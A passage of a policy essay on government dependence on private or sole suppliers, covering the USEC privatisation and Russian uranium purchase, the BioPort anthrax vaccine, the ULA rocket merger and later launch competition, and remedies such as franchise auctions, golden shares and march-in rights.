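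Another rule, aimed at who uses the chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 2,400 A100 chips. The requirement can also apply to chips already in place if the operator later starts selling that much computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule kept the exemption for approved companies in the UAE and formally cancelled Biden's rules on the spread of AI technology, including a control on exporting some model weights.

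This addresses a danger that rules about ownership and location can miss, because a Chinese company can rent chips over the internet without owning them or taking them to China. The limit applies to American-owned data centres abroad as well as to G42's.

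## Giving a public duty to a profit-making firm

Governments have asked private companies to carry out public duties, such as disposing of another country's weapons material. Supporters expect a private firm to do this more cheaply, because its owners keep whatever it saves and so press managers to cut waste. A company can also sign contracts that last for decades, while a government agency usually has to ask Congress for money every year.

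Supporters also expect a well-written contract to make the company want what the government wants, but a firm can profit from a public duty and still prefer to do less of it. Suppose the government pays a firm $100 for each kilogram of dangerous material it destroys, and the work costs $80. The firm earns $20 a kilogram, but if it could use the same factory to make something else at a profit of $30 a kilogram, it would rather destroy less. The United States ran into this problem when it gave a uranium company the job of buying Russian weapons material and then sold the company to private investors.

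### An agent to buy Russian uranium

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had far more weapons uranium than it needed and little money to guard it. In February 1993 it agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes over 20 years, enough for more than 20,000 nuclear weapons. Russia would dilute the uranium into power-station fuel before shipping it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) puts the expected price at about $12 billion.

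Each government remained responsible for the agreement but appointed an executive agent to carry it out. Russia chose Tenex, its state nuclear trading company, and the United States chose the government-owned United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). Congress had created USEC in 1992 to take over the Department of Energy's enrichment business, which had plants in Ohio and Kentucky. USEC would buy the diluted uranium and resell it to electricity companies, so officials expected the purchase to cost taxpayers nothing.

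USEC already supplied most American nuclear power stations and could fit the Russian fuel into its existing contracts. According to Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, the government also wanted USEC to control the Russian fuel because it planned to sell the company, and that control would make it worth more.

A 1997 agreement required USEC, as the government's agent, to negotiate prices and quantities with Tenex, report to the government every year and warn it of any problem that threatened deliveries. USEC could resign on 30 days' notice but would have to keep buying until the end of the following year. The government could replace USEC or appoint a second agent, so USEC, though the sole buyer, did not hold an exclusive licence.

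USEC held exclusive commercial rights to atomic vapor laser isotope separation (AVLIS), a different laser enrichment process from SILEX. The Department of Energy had spent more than $1.7 billion developing AVLIS, and officials expected it to replace the old diffusion plants, which used enormous amounts of electricity.

### The sale of 1998

The Clinton administration justified the sale mainly by saying that Congress had ordered it. In the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), Treasury official Gary Gensler defended the decision as the culmination of a process that laws of 1992 and 1996 had required. The case for selling at all came largely from Congress. Government Executive's *Meltdown* quotes Representative Dan Schaefer, who said in 1995 that private owners would run the business better and more cheaply. But USEC was doing fairly well under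 government ownership, and paid the Treasury $325 million in dividends from 1993 through 1996.

The 1996 law allowed a sale only if USEC would remain viable, both plants would keep running and the country would keep a reliable domestic uranium industry. Within those limits, the Treasury had to get the highest price it could. It turned down a $1.9 billion offer from a group led by the investment firm Carlyle and sold shares to the public. This left USEC with $500 million of debt, compared with $1.2 billion under Carlyle's plan. The Treasury also expected the share sale to raise about $40 million more than Carlyle's offer and to eliminate about 500 jobs in the first two years, rather than more than 1,700.

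The sale in July 1998 brought in nearly $1.9 billion, including the $500 million that USEC borrowed, and the government also kept about $1.2 billion of the company's cash. In return, USEC got a lease on the plants for a nominal rent, electricity for less than 2 cents a kilowatt-hour and about 73 million pounds of natural uranium that the Department of Energy had transferred to it. The government remained responsible for nearly all the cost of cleaning up old contamination.

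It is hard to say whether taxpayers got a fair price. In 1995, GAO estimated that USEC's future profits were worth $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion to the government, but that a sale would return only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. Much of the gap arose because GAO valued those profits using the government's low borrowing rate, a rate suited to fairly safe income. USEC's profits were riskier than that, and its shares, which sold for $14.25 in July 1998, had fallen to $3.50 by March 2000.

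The people who advised on the sale also had a stake in it. USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, recommended selling shares after the chairman waived the ethics rules on financial interests for him. If Carlyle had bought the company instead, it might have brought in its own managers, so the government needed independent advice on the choice more than usual. Timbers's salary later rose from $325,000 to $600,000, plus a bonus and stock options. He said an outside firm had compared his pay with that at similar companies.

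### When importing less raised profit

The uranium industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which describe the effort needed to raise the share of uranium-235. USEC paid Tenex by the unit, buying 18.9 million units for $1.6 billion from 1995 through October 2000, according to GAO, or about $85 each. The price was fixed except for inflation adjustments, and by late 2000 the market price was about 10 per cent lower.

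USEC might have wanted to import less because, for most of the year, making one more unit at home cost less than buying one from Russia. Richard Miller, a policy analyst for the plant workers' union, gave figures to the House Committee on Commerce. The Russian units cost $88 including shipping. USEC's own units cost more than $95 on average, but most of the plants' expenses did not depend on how much they produced, so one more unit cost only about $60, except in summer, when electricity was expensive.

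Based on these figures, the table shows USEC's profit on one unit sold under its older contracts, at an average of about $110, and under a new contract, at $80.

| Source of the unit | Added cost | Profit under an older contract | Profit under a new contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $88 | $22 | −$8 |
| USEC's own plants | $60 | $50 | $20 |

USEC could make money on a Russian unit and still prefer to produce one itself. If p is the price of an imported unit and m is the cost of making one more at home, then as long as sales stay the same and the plants have room, importing less raises profit whenever:

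p > m

Each unit imported at $88 instead of produced for $60 reduced profit by $28, whatever the selling price. The Russian agreement called for about 5.5 million units a year, so the lost profit would total $154 million if the $60 cost applied all year, or about $103 million if it applied for only eight months. Miller said USEC put the cost to shareholders at about $100 million a year.

The conflict was visible before the sale. In 1996 Falkenrath put the Russian price at $82 and USEC's own cost at $60, a loss of $22 on each imported unit. He also pointed out that USEC would be paying Russia's atomic energy ministry, one of its three main competitors.

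But resigning was risky for USEC, because another company might then import the same fuel and sell it to USEC's customers. Its shareholders would gain most if the imports stopped altogether. Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the Russian purchase, estimated in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* that USEC's profits would then roughly triple. His estimate included the higher price that USEC could charge for its natural uranium if Russia's stayed off the market.

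Shelby Brewer, who had overseen the enrichment business as an Energy Department official in the 1980s, told the committee that the Russian fuel by then benefited USEC. To replace it, the company would need new electricity contracts at perhaps 3 cents a kilowatt-hour. A diffusion plant uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, so one more cent per kilowatt-hour raises the cost of a unit from $60 to about $85, close to the Russian price. The conflict therefore depended heavily on cheap electricity from the government. Neff suggested raising USEC's power costs or charging it a fee for each unit it produced above a certain level. Either would have made imports more attractive without a change of owner.

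### Two sellers of natural uranium

The sale created another conflict, which did more to interrupt deliveries. The value of the Russian fuel came from the enrichment work and the natural uranium that went into it. From 1997 USEC paid only for the enrichment, which was about two-thirds of the total value. Instead of paying for the natural uranium, it gave Russia an equal amount, and Russia had to find buyers for it.

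USEC was also trying to sell natural uranium. According to Neff's Arms Control Association article, officials had transferred large stocks to the company to increase its value, and USEC's sale documents committed it to selling more than 60 million pounds by July 2005. Three Western companies that had provisionally agreed to buy Russia's uranium then asked to revise the terms. Neff had warned officials about this in May 1998, and Senator Pete Domenici, who helped write the law on USEC's sale, wrote to the national security adviser in June, but the Treasury went ahead with the sale in July.

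In September President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that he was going to announce the end of the agreement. Clinton persuaded him to wait, and in October Congress provided $325 million to buy the uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries.

USEC was only partly to blame. American and European trade restrictions limited what Russia could sell, and Russia refused to go below a minimum price when the market fell. But the uranium stocks that had helped the Treasury sell USEC for more also had a cost. The government paid part of it within months by buying Russian uranium, though it received 28 million pounds of uranium in return.

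### Stiglitz's objections

Joseph Stiglitz had argued against the sale inside the administration as a member and then chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. He told the House Committee on Commerce that the sale had large risks and almost no benefits.

His main objection was the conflict over imports. Stiglitz did not think that supervision would solve it, or that USEC would behave well merely because the government could appoint another agent. His council also doubted the promised benefits:

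- USEC had already made most of the likely efficiency gains as a government company.
- It had only a few competitors, all largely state-owned, so private ownership would not bring the usual pressure from rivals.
- AVLIS had limited prospects, so raising private money for it was a weak reason to sell.
- The proceeds would help to balance the budget in one year, but the government would give up USEC's later profits.

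Stiglitz also objected to counting the natural uranium as part of the gain, since the government could have sold uranium without selling the company. He thought more public discussion might have stopped the sale.

As evidence that the conflict was real, Stiglitz described how USEC refused a Russian offer to sell it more fuel. According to the Arms Control Association article, Russia asked USEC in July 1996 to take fuel made from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium the next year instead of 10. USEC cited its power and labour commitments and offered to take 12. It then asked US officials to approve 12 without telling them about the larger offer. Stiglitz alleged that USEC also paid to keep the arrangement secret. Officials found out, and by November the contract provided for 18 tonnes in 1997 and 30 tonnes by 1999.

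This is good evidence that USEC's commercial interests could slow the removal of weapons material. But the government still owned the company in 1996, so the episode can't show what further effect private ownership had.

### USEC's defence and its request for money

Timbers pointed out that by April 2000 the company had bought fuel made from the equivalent of 3,254 warheads and paid Russia more than $1.3 billion, over half of it since the sale. It was ahead of the original 1993 schedule. Charles Yulish, a USEC vice president, told Government Executive that somebody had to pay Russia and that the government had chosen not to use $8 billion of taxpayers' money.

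Officials at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Department of Energy told GAO that USEC had done its job satisfactorily. It had consistently paid for deliveries and accepted them on time. GAO counted five delays between 1995 and 2000. Three occurred because Russia could not sell its natural uranium, one involved faulty shipping cylinders, and one involved a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia.

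In 1999, however, USEC considered resigning unless the government paid it $200 million over two years. Timbers later told Congress that the Russian fuel cost more than its selling price. That was true of new contracts, but GAO found that USEC's average selling price was still above what it paid Russia. The company wanted compensation for profits it had expected when it was privatized but would no longer make.

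Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied that USEC's figures were too general to support the request and that its real need might be "much lower, or zero". His department had to rely on USEC for the cost figures it needed to check the claim. USEC said it had supplied everything the government asked for. In December 1999 the company decided to stay on without the money because giving up the programme would cost it more in the long run.

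### Supervision by committee

Clinton created the Enrichment Oversight Committee by executive order in May 1998, two months before the sale. It brought together about a dozen agencies under the National Security Council. The order required the committee to monitor the Russian purchase, study the effects on the American uranium industry and set up procedures for choosing another agent if necessary.

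When GAO asked for records of the committee's meetings and decisions, officials said there were none. The committee met informally when a problem came up, usually with only the agencies concerned. When USEC threatened to resign, the committee had no procedures for replacing it. Officials interviewed several possible replacements but gave GAO no analysis of their strengths and weaknesses. A National Security Council official said a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to leave.

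The committee's reports to Congress for 1998 and 1999 found no serious harm to the domestic uranium industry, though GAO could not tell what the finding was based on. The committee's August 2000 report found that there had been harm.

GAO concluded that the purchase had benefited national security by removing more than 100 tonnes of weapons-grade material from Russia. But it wanted a written plan for replacing USEC, partly to remind the company that this was the government's priority. The Department of Energy replied that GAO had paid too much attention to procedure and too little to the government's successes. It also said the committee would have had more than a year to choose a replacement, since USEC had to keep buying after it resigned. That is a reasonable answer for an orderly resignation, but the requirement to keep buying would not have helped if USEC had run out of money.

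The Treasury's own contract with USEC had a different weakness. It required the company to keep both plants open until 2005 unless its credit rating fell below investment grade. In February 2000 USEC announced lower expected earnings, a smaller dividend and a plan to buy back 20 million shares. Standard & Poor's lowered the rating soon afterwards, and in June the company announced it would stop enrichment at the Ohio plant.

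Miller accused USEC of using the buyback to lower its credit rating and escape the promise. Timbers denied it and said the rating agencies would have paid most attention to the expected 60 per cent fall in earnings. He may have been right, but the Treasury had still agreed to release USEC from the promise if its rating fell, and USEC's own financial decisions could help cause that. The Department of Energy then announced that it would spend $630 million, much of it to keep the plant ready to restart.

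### AVLIS, the last Russian shipment and Centrus

USEC stopped work on AVLIS in June 1999, less than a year after the sale. In that time it had spent more than $100 million on the process. In June 1998 Timbers had told the board that every day of delay in selling the company would also delay AVLIS. He later explained that the process did enrich uranium, but the equipment could not run long enough between overhauls to give an adequate return.

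Stopping AVLIS may well have been the right decision, and a willingness to abandon failing projects is one benefit that supporters of private ownership hope for. The mistake was to rely on AVLIS as a reason for the sale when rival bidders and Stiglitz's council doubted it would work. Stopping it left USEC with nearly 50-year-old diffusion plants and no replacement ready.

The Russian purchase turned out much better. USEC and Tenex agreed on a new price tied to the market, which removed the main complaint behind the $200 million request. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. By then Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, keeping to the original 20-year schedule.

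In the same year, USEC closed its remaining enrichment plant, in Kentucky. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. The only commercial enrichment plant left in the country belonged to the European company Urenco.

Centrus now runs 16 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, where USEC had one of its diffusion plants. They produce HALEU, a more highly enriched fuel for new types of reactor. Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026) reports that the company has signed a $900 million contract with the Department of Energy to expand production. According to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), it has begun shipping new centrifuges to the site and has $5.4 billion of contingent enrichment orders. Centrus reported a net profit of $31.6 million for the quarter, but a loss of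 $9.4 million on its own adjusted measure.

Centrus Energy still depends partly on Russian enriched uranium. Congress banned imports of it in 2024 but allowed temporary exceptions, and *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) says the government has approved the company's committed Russian deliveries for 2026 and 2027.

### What private ownership changed

Much of USEC's decline would probably have happened under any owner. Its competitors' centrifuges used far less electricity than its diffusion plants. By Timbers' figures, the world price of enrichment fell 15 per cent in the 22 months after the sale and demand fell 18 per cent. The Russian purchase also displaced nearly half of USEC's production. Because its fixed costs were spread over fewer units, its average cost rose from $78.50 a unit in 1995 to $97 in 2000, according to Miller. If the government had kept the company, taxpayers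 would have borne losses that fell on shareholders.

Private ownership made the Russian purchase harder to manage. As Falkenrath had pointed out, a government owner could tell USEC to accept a lower profit. After the sale, officials had to bargain with a company that controlled much of the information they needed and answered to its shareholders. Starting in July 1999, USEC also spent about $100 million buying back 10 million of its shares, during the same period it asked the government for $200 million. Timbers said the shares had looked like a good investment, but within a year they had lost more than half their value.

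Government ownership would have helped only if officials had used their authority. Falkenrath blamed them for the early problems, because USEC had acted as any company in its position would. Congress had told it to make a profit, and until late 1995 senior security officials largely let it set American policy on the Russian purchase.

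## Dependence on one supplier and the terms that limit it

When USEC threatened to stop buying Russian uranium, the officials who supervised it had no replacement ready. Agencies that depend on one firm often say they have no choice, because demand can support only one qualified supplier. This can be true of vaccines or large rockets, because a maker must pay for a specialised plant, trained staff and government approval before it sells anything, and the government may not buy enough to cover those costs for two firms.

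The number of suppliers that demand can support also depends on what the government will pay. Suppose (with invented figures) that a plant costs 60 a year to keep ready, each unit costs 4 to make, and the government needs 10 units a year. One plant costs 100 a year and two cost 160. The extra 60 buys protection against a shutdown. If the only plant has a 10 per cent chance of shutting down in any year, a reserve plant is worth its cost if a shutdown would do more than 600 of damage. If competition between the plants also lowers prices, the reserve is worth having even if the risk is smaller.

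### BioPort and the anthrax vaccine

In 1998 the US military began a programme to vaccinate all 2.4 million of its troops against anthrax. Only one plant in the country, owned by the state of Michigan, had a licence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make the vaccine. According to GAO's *Contract Management* (1999), FDA inspectors had found so many manufacturing problems there in 1997 that the plant could have lost its licence. Production stopped early in 1998, and Michigan then sold the plant to a new company, BioPort. The Department of Defense paid for much of the renovation because it feared losing its only source.

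BioPort soon ran short of money. In 1999 the department agreed to raise the price from $4.36 to $10.64 a dose and to cut the order from 7.6 million doses to 5.3 million, according to Pink Sheet's *BioPort*. The contract's value nearly doubled, from $25.7 million to $49.8 million, for 30 per cent less vaccine. The department also advanced the company $18.7 million to pay its creditors. GAO's April 2000 testimony, *Contract Management*, noted that the advance was interest-free.

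The plant may have sold the vaccine for less than it cost to make when the state owned it, so the higher price does not prove that BioPort exploited its position. But the department could not refuse to pay it. The money did not restore the supply, because BioPort still needed FDA approval for the renovated plant, which it did not get until January 2002. In the meantime the military ran down its stocks and from July 2000 limited vaccination to troops in the most dangerous areas.

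The government then tried to find another supplier. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services signed an $877.5 million contract for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, according to GAO. The developer, VaxGen, missed a deadline to start a clinical trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. GAO warned the following year that officials might repeat their mistakes, and that biotechnology companies doubted the government could say clearly what it wanted.

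The department went back to BioPort's successor, Emergent BioSolutions. CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* put the new contract at up to $448 million for 18.75 million doses, or as much as $24 a dose. Emergent also makes a newer vaccine that the FDA approved in 2023. The government was willing to spend $877.5 million on an alternative, so weak demand can't fully explain this dependence. It had waited until it needed a second vaccine before paying anyone to develop one, and then relied on a single inexperienced company.

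### The merger that created United Launch Alliance

In the mid-1990s the Air Force planned to choose one company to build its next generation of rockets. Forecasters then predicted enough commercial satellite launches to support two companies, so in 1997 the Air Force kept both Lockheed Martin and the business that became Boeing's. The commercial customers never appeared, and the two companies depended mainly on the Air Force. In 2005 they proposed to combine their rocket businesses as United Launch Alliance (ULA).

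Moiseyev (2006), in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, set out the Federal Trade Commission staff's objections. The staff argued that the merger would create a "durable monopoly", because a new competitor would need many years and more than $1 billion to develop a rocket, and longer still to earn the trust of customers whose satellites cost about $1 billion each. The government was preparing to pay the companies nearly $550 million a year for infrastructure, and they said the merger would save it about $150 million a year on this. The staff doubted that a monopolist would pass on much of the saving.

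The Department of Defense (2006) agreed that the savings did not justify the loss of competition, but supported the merger for other reasons. Government policy required two families of rockets, so that a failure in one would not stop all launches. With one family, recovering from a failure took seven months on average and could take as long as 23. ULA would keep both families, Lockheed's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV, and run them with a single workforce, which would launch more often. Two older rockets had failed less when launch rates were higher, according to the department's records from 1973 to 2003.

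The department also expected ULA to move satellites from one rocket to the other without negotiating a second contract. In one recent case, Boeing had used batteries developed by Lockheed to fix a fault in the Delta IV, but only after more than two months of contract talks.

The FTC let the merger proceed in October 2006. Its consent order dealt only with side effects, such as the risk that ULA would pass other satellite makers' secrets to its owners, and contained no measures to restore competition between the two companies. SpaceX objected in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006), but it had not yet put anything in orbit.

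GAO's *The Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Competitive Procurement* (2014) gives the launch programme's funding as $1.04 billion in 2007 and $3.13 billion in 2012. A second company would have been worth $150 million a year if it had lowered spending by roughly 14 per cent in 2007 or 5 per cent in 2012. The comparison is imprecise because each year's funding included rockets for later launches, but it suggests that the government could have kept two competitors for a modest extra cost if it had been willing to go on subsidising both.

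### Rising costs and SpaceX's entry

ULA was reliable but expensive. By early 2014 it had launched 50 government missions, nearly all successfully. In 2010 the programme's own estimates showed prices rising at a rate the Pentagon could not sustain. SpaceNews later reported GAO's finding that the programme's unit costs had risen 222 per cent over two decades, after adjusting for inflation. Some of that increase came from the collapse of commercial demand that had prompted the merger.

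NASA did more than the Pentagon to create a competitor. In 2008 it awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station, which gave the company a customer for its Falcon 9 rocket. The Air Force certified the rocket for military satellites in May 2015. The monopoly had lasted almost nine years, so Moiseyev's staff had been right that entry would be slow.

Prices improved before SpaceX won any of this work. In December 2013 the Pentagon agreed to buy 35 rocket cores from ULA, expecting to save $4.4 billion compared with an earlier budget. GAO thought the prospect of competition had probably helped. The deal also gave ULA an advantage over newcomers. The government was already paying it to stay ready for eight launches a year, so ULA could bid for another launch at only the added cost. ULA still did not enter the first competition, and in 2016 SpaceX, the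 only bidder, won a GPS satellite launch for $82.7 million.

Space Force officials estimated that competition saved $7.1 billion between 2012 and 2021, according to GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025). Their organisation ran the competitions, and the estimate depends on what ULA would have charged without them. Prices announced by Space Systems Command (2025) give the estimate some support. It assigned seven launches to SpaceX for $845.8 million and two to ULA for $427.6 million, which averages $121 million and $214 million per launch, though some missions are harder than others.

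In 1997 officials forecast too many launches, and in 2006 the Department of Defense forecast too few. It predicted no growth for the life of the programme, but by 2025 it was planning about 85 launches in five years, up from 40 in the previous five. If the government had chosen a permanent monopoly based on the 2006 forecast, it would have shut out the company that now launches most of these satellites.

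### The launch market in 2026

In April 2025 the Space Force divided its 54 most demanding launches among SpaceX (28), ULA (19) and Blue Origin (7). A year and a half later, all three still had contracts, but the Space Force was relying mostly on SpaceX. A side booster on ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, malfunctioned in February 2026, and the Space Force stopped using the rocket for military missions. In March it moved a GPS launch to SpaceX (Curry, 2026, *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline, executes launch provider exchange*). By October it had moved six launches in total, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

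On 15 November, ULA's Vulcan rocket failed ten minutes into a flight and destroyed 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. It was the first mission failure in ULA's history, according to *Rocket from Boeing-Lockheed firm fails mid-flight, destroys payload of Amazon satellites* (Roulette, 2026). Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its launchpad in May and has not flown since.

The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contracts let the Space Force trade missions between companies, with SpaceX taking the urgent ones and ULA getting later ones in exchange. In 2006 the Pentagon wanted the merger partly because a single company could make such transfers quickly, but a clause in two competitors' contracts now allows the same thing.

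SpaceX, however, has stopped taking new bookings for the Falcon 9 and plans to replace it with the much larger Starship. Dreier (2026) points out in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* that Starship can so far release only SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, and that nobody outside the company knows how much Falcon capacity SpaceX will keep for the government. SpaceX also competes with some of the customers that need its rockets, much as AT&T owned cables that competed with COMSAT's satellites.

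The market research firm Quilty Space expects a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, according to *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026). The Space Force keeps approving more companies to compete for launches, including two in July. But Quilty found that established rocket makers usually flew new rockets two to four years late, and that new companies averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years, so approving a company to bid does not give the government a backup it can rely on. The shortage also shows that a government can depend on one supplier when demand is high, if the others can't deliver.

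### How a government loses bargaining power

Before awarding a contract, a government can use rival bids to get better terms. Afterwards, the winner builds the plant, trains the staff and learns from its mistakes, while the losers move their engineers to other work. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change from many bidders to one partner the "fundamental transformation".

A simple formula gives the limit on what the supplier can then charge. Suppose a rival could make each unit for a price r, switching to that rival would cost S, and the government still needs Q units. The government does better to stay with its supplier at any price up to:

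r + S/Q

If r is 100, S is 300 and the government needs 10 units, the supplier can charge up to 130 per unit. If the government needs only 3 units, the limit rises to 200, because the switching cost S is spread over fewer units. S includes the harm from going without the product while a new supplier gets ready. For the anthrax vaccine, that meant years without protection for some troops, so a rival's lower price would hardly have mattered.

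A supplier in financial trouble can have as much bargaining power as a healthy one. The Pentagon could have cancelled BioPort's contract or charged it for late deliveries, but either step might have bankrupted the only licensed manufacturer. Penalties for poor performance work only if the government can manage without the firm.

### Auctioning the monopoly

Harold Demsetz proposed in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that a government could get a competitive price from a monopoly by making firms compete for the right to be the monopolist. The government should choose the firm that promises customers the lowest price for a given quality. If several firms could each serve the market at a cost of 10 a unit, bidding should bring the price down to about 10.

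In Demsetz's proposal, firms compete for the monopoly by bidding the price they will charge customers, and the lowest bid wins. If the government instead sells the monopoly to the highest bidder, firms will offer up to the value of the monopoly profit and customers will still pay the monopoly price. The Treasury's instructions to get the highest price for USEC were closer to this kind of sale. Demsetz's proposal also requires enough bidders who do not collude, all of whom can get the necessary materials and skills.

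Williamson replied in 1976 that the auction settles only the opening price. No long contract can foresee every change in costs or technology, so the parties will have to renegotiate, and by then the government will have no other bidder. They could agree in advance to adjust the price to costs, but then somebody would have to check the costs, and the government would again be regulating a monopoly.

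If the government instead auctions shorter contracts regularly, the current holder has an advantage over other bidders because it knows the true costs and has experienced staff. A new winner would also need the holder's plant. The holder has a reason to exaggerate the plant's value, and if it expects to be paid too little, it will stop maintaining the plant as the contract nears its end.

Williamson's example was cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970 the city chose a company that offered basic service for $1.70 a month, far less than its rivals bid. The company fell behind schedule and said its costs were higher than expected, and the city relaxed the terms instead of starting again.

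The government could own the plant and auction only the right to run it, as it could have done with the uranium enrichment plants that contractors once operated for a fee. This removes the dispute over the plant's value, though the outgoing operator still has the experienced staff. Auctions suit products that bidders already know how to make. When the technology is unproven, the lowest bid or the fastest schedule may come from the company that has most underestimated the work, which is roughly what happened with VaxGen.

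### Price rules, audits and regulatory capture

A fixed price rewards a supplier for cutting costs, but a sole supplier that runs out of money can ask for a higher price, as BioPort did. If the government instead pays the supplier's actual costs plus a fee, the supplier has less reason to cut costs, and the government needs auditors who can judge which costs are necessary.

The Pentagon promised such audits when it defended the ULA merger, saying it would obtain certified cost data and use them to set prices. GAO's 2014 report shows that it fell well short of this. The Pentagon had waived its rights to some cost data in return for lower prices on bulk purchases. It had also reclassified the programme in 2007, which ended several reporting requirements that it later restored on GAO's advice. Because it paid for hardware and staff under separate contracts, it could not work out what a single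 launch cost. Officials collected detailed figures on engines and subcontractors only after the 2010 estimates alarmed them, and then negotiated a better deal.

Audits matter less when several companies compete on a fixed price, because the government can compare their bids. *GAO Urges Air Force to Adjust EELV Procurement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that GAO expected the Air Force to have "significantly less insight" into costs under that arrangement. If the government gives up cost data and the competitors later leave, it will have neither the data nor rival bids with which to judge the price.

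Dependence can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firm it regulates rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because each firm has much more at stake than any individual voter. A sole supplier has further advantages because officials rely on it for information and their own programme fails if the firm does. In 2011 GAO criticised the Pentagon for using contractors' figures to plan its purchases from ULA.

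The Pentagon's need for the vaccine is enough to explain its generosity to BioPort, though that generosity could look like capture. The FDA, which did not have a vaccination programme to protect, withheld approval for about four years while the military's stocks ran down. This is a good argument for keeping the agency that certifies a product separate from the one that buys it.

### Directors and special shares

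A government can appoint directors to a company's board, as it did at COMSAT. These directors see the company's plans early, but they are usually a minority of the board and also have a legal duty to the company. The naval officer who attended RCA's meetings could only give advice. A board seat helps mainly when the government can act on what its directors learn.

A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder a veto over listed decisions. Britain has held them in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, mainly to limit foreign control. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. It lets the president block certain plant closures and moves of production abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government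 would use its veto.

A veto can stop a company from closing a factory, but it can't make the factory efficient or fund it, and it would have done little for BioPort. Officials can also use a veto to protect jobs for political reasons, unless the terms limit its use to security reasons.

Ordinary shares give less control. When the government took almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to have no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters, but it got the right to buy more shares at a set price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. This right makes a sale more expensive for the other shareholders but doesn't forbid it.

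### Expiry dates and march-in rights

An expiry date makes the government reconsider a licence without having to prove that the firm has done anything wrong. It is useful only if another supplier is ready by then. The Evelyns' gunpowder contracts were short, but the crown had no other English supplier.

The Space Force tries to avoid depending on one supplier by letting new companies compete. For its less demanding launches, it reopens the list of approved companies every year, and a company needs one successful flight before it can win an order. For the most demanding launches, it chose three companies in 2025 and cannot add others until the five-year ordering period ends. This gives the three companies more certainty, but it meant the Space Force could not add a fourth when two of them had problems in 2026.

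Christian's *Should the DoD Go Marching-in?* lists the main grounds for using march-in rights to license a federally funded invention to another company: the owner is not taking effective steps to put it to use, the public has an unmet health or safety need, or the owner is not meeting legal requirements for public use. An agency can also act if the owner breaks a promise to manufacture in the United States.

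By 2024 no agency had used march-in rights. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had refused every petition, most of them about expensive drugs, including one in March 2023 about the cancer medicine Xtandi. Christian suggests the Pentagon has not needed march-in rights because it has other tools, such as secrecy orders and export controls. Those tools can keep a technology from spreading, but they do not create a second manufacturer.

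In 2010, patients with a rare inherited disease petitioned NIH to license other manufacturers of the drug Fabrazyme. A virus had contaminated the plant where Genzyme made it, and patients were getting reduced doses. NIH refused because a new manufacturer would need years of testing and approval, by which time Genzyme expected to have recovered. A licence gives another company permission to use the patent, but not a working plant or the knowledge of how to run it.

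The threat of overriding a patent works better when other companies already make the product. After the anthrax letters of October 2001, the government wanted a large stock of the antibiotic Cipro. Officials threatened to use a separate law on government use of patents to buy copies from other manufacturers, and Bayer cut its price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. *Of Monopolies and Monocultures* (Duan, 2020) includes the response to bioterrorism after September 11 among cases where patents have conflicted with national security.

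In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Harvard University that his department was starting the march-in process against its federally funded patents. He accused Harvard of failing to meet its legal obligations to disclose inventions and favour American manufacturing. His letter demanded a list of the patents but did not license any of them. It came during a wider conflict between the administration and Harvard, and no shortage or urgent need prompted it. Agencies had declined to use march-in rights to help patients, but the administration could evidently use them as a threat in a political dispute.

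### Second sources in defence procurement

A second source is another supplier qualified to make the same product, kept as a check or a reserve. The government may pay the first company to teach the second, or buy a different product that does the same job. Either way it gives up some of the savings that come from experience.

For example, suppose the average cost of a missile falls by 10 per cent each time a company doubles the number it makes. If 100 missiles cost 100 each, one company can make 200 for 90 each, or 18,000 in total. Two companies making 100 each would spend 20,000, and qualifying the second company might cost another 1,000. Competition would have to reduce the 20,000 by 15 per cent to match the single supplier's costs. But a single supplier might charge much more than its costs.

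Early studies of US military purchases differed widely on how much the government saved by introducing competition for products it had previously bought from one company. Lovett and Norton, at the Army Procurement Research Office, calculated in 1978 that the savings averaged about 11 per cent. A 1979 study at the Institute for Defense Analyses put the average at about a third. James Anton and Dennis Yao, who surveyed this research in 1990, thought its methods were too weak to show how much competition saves.

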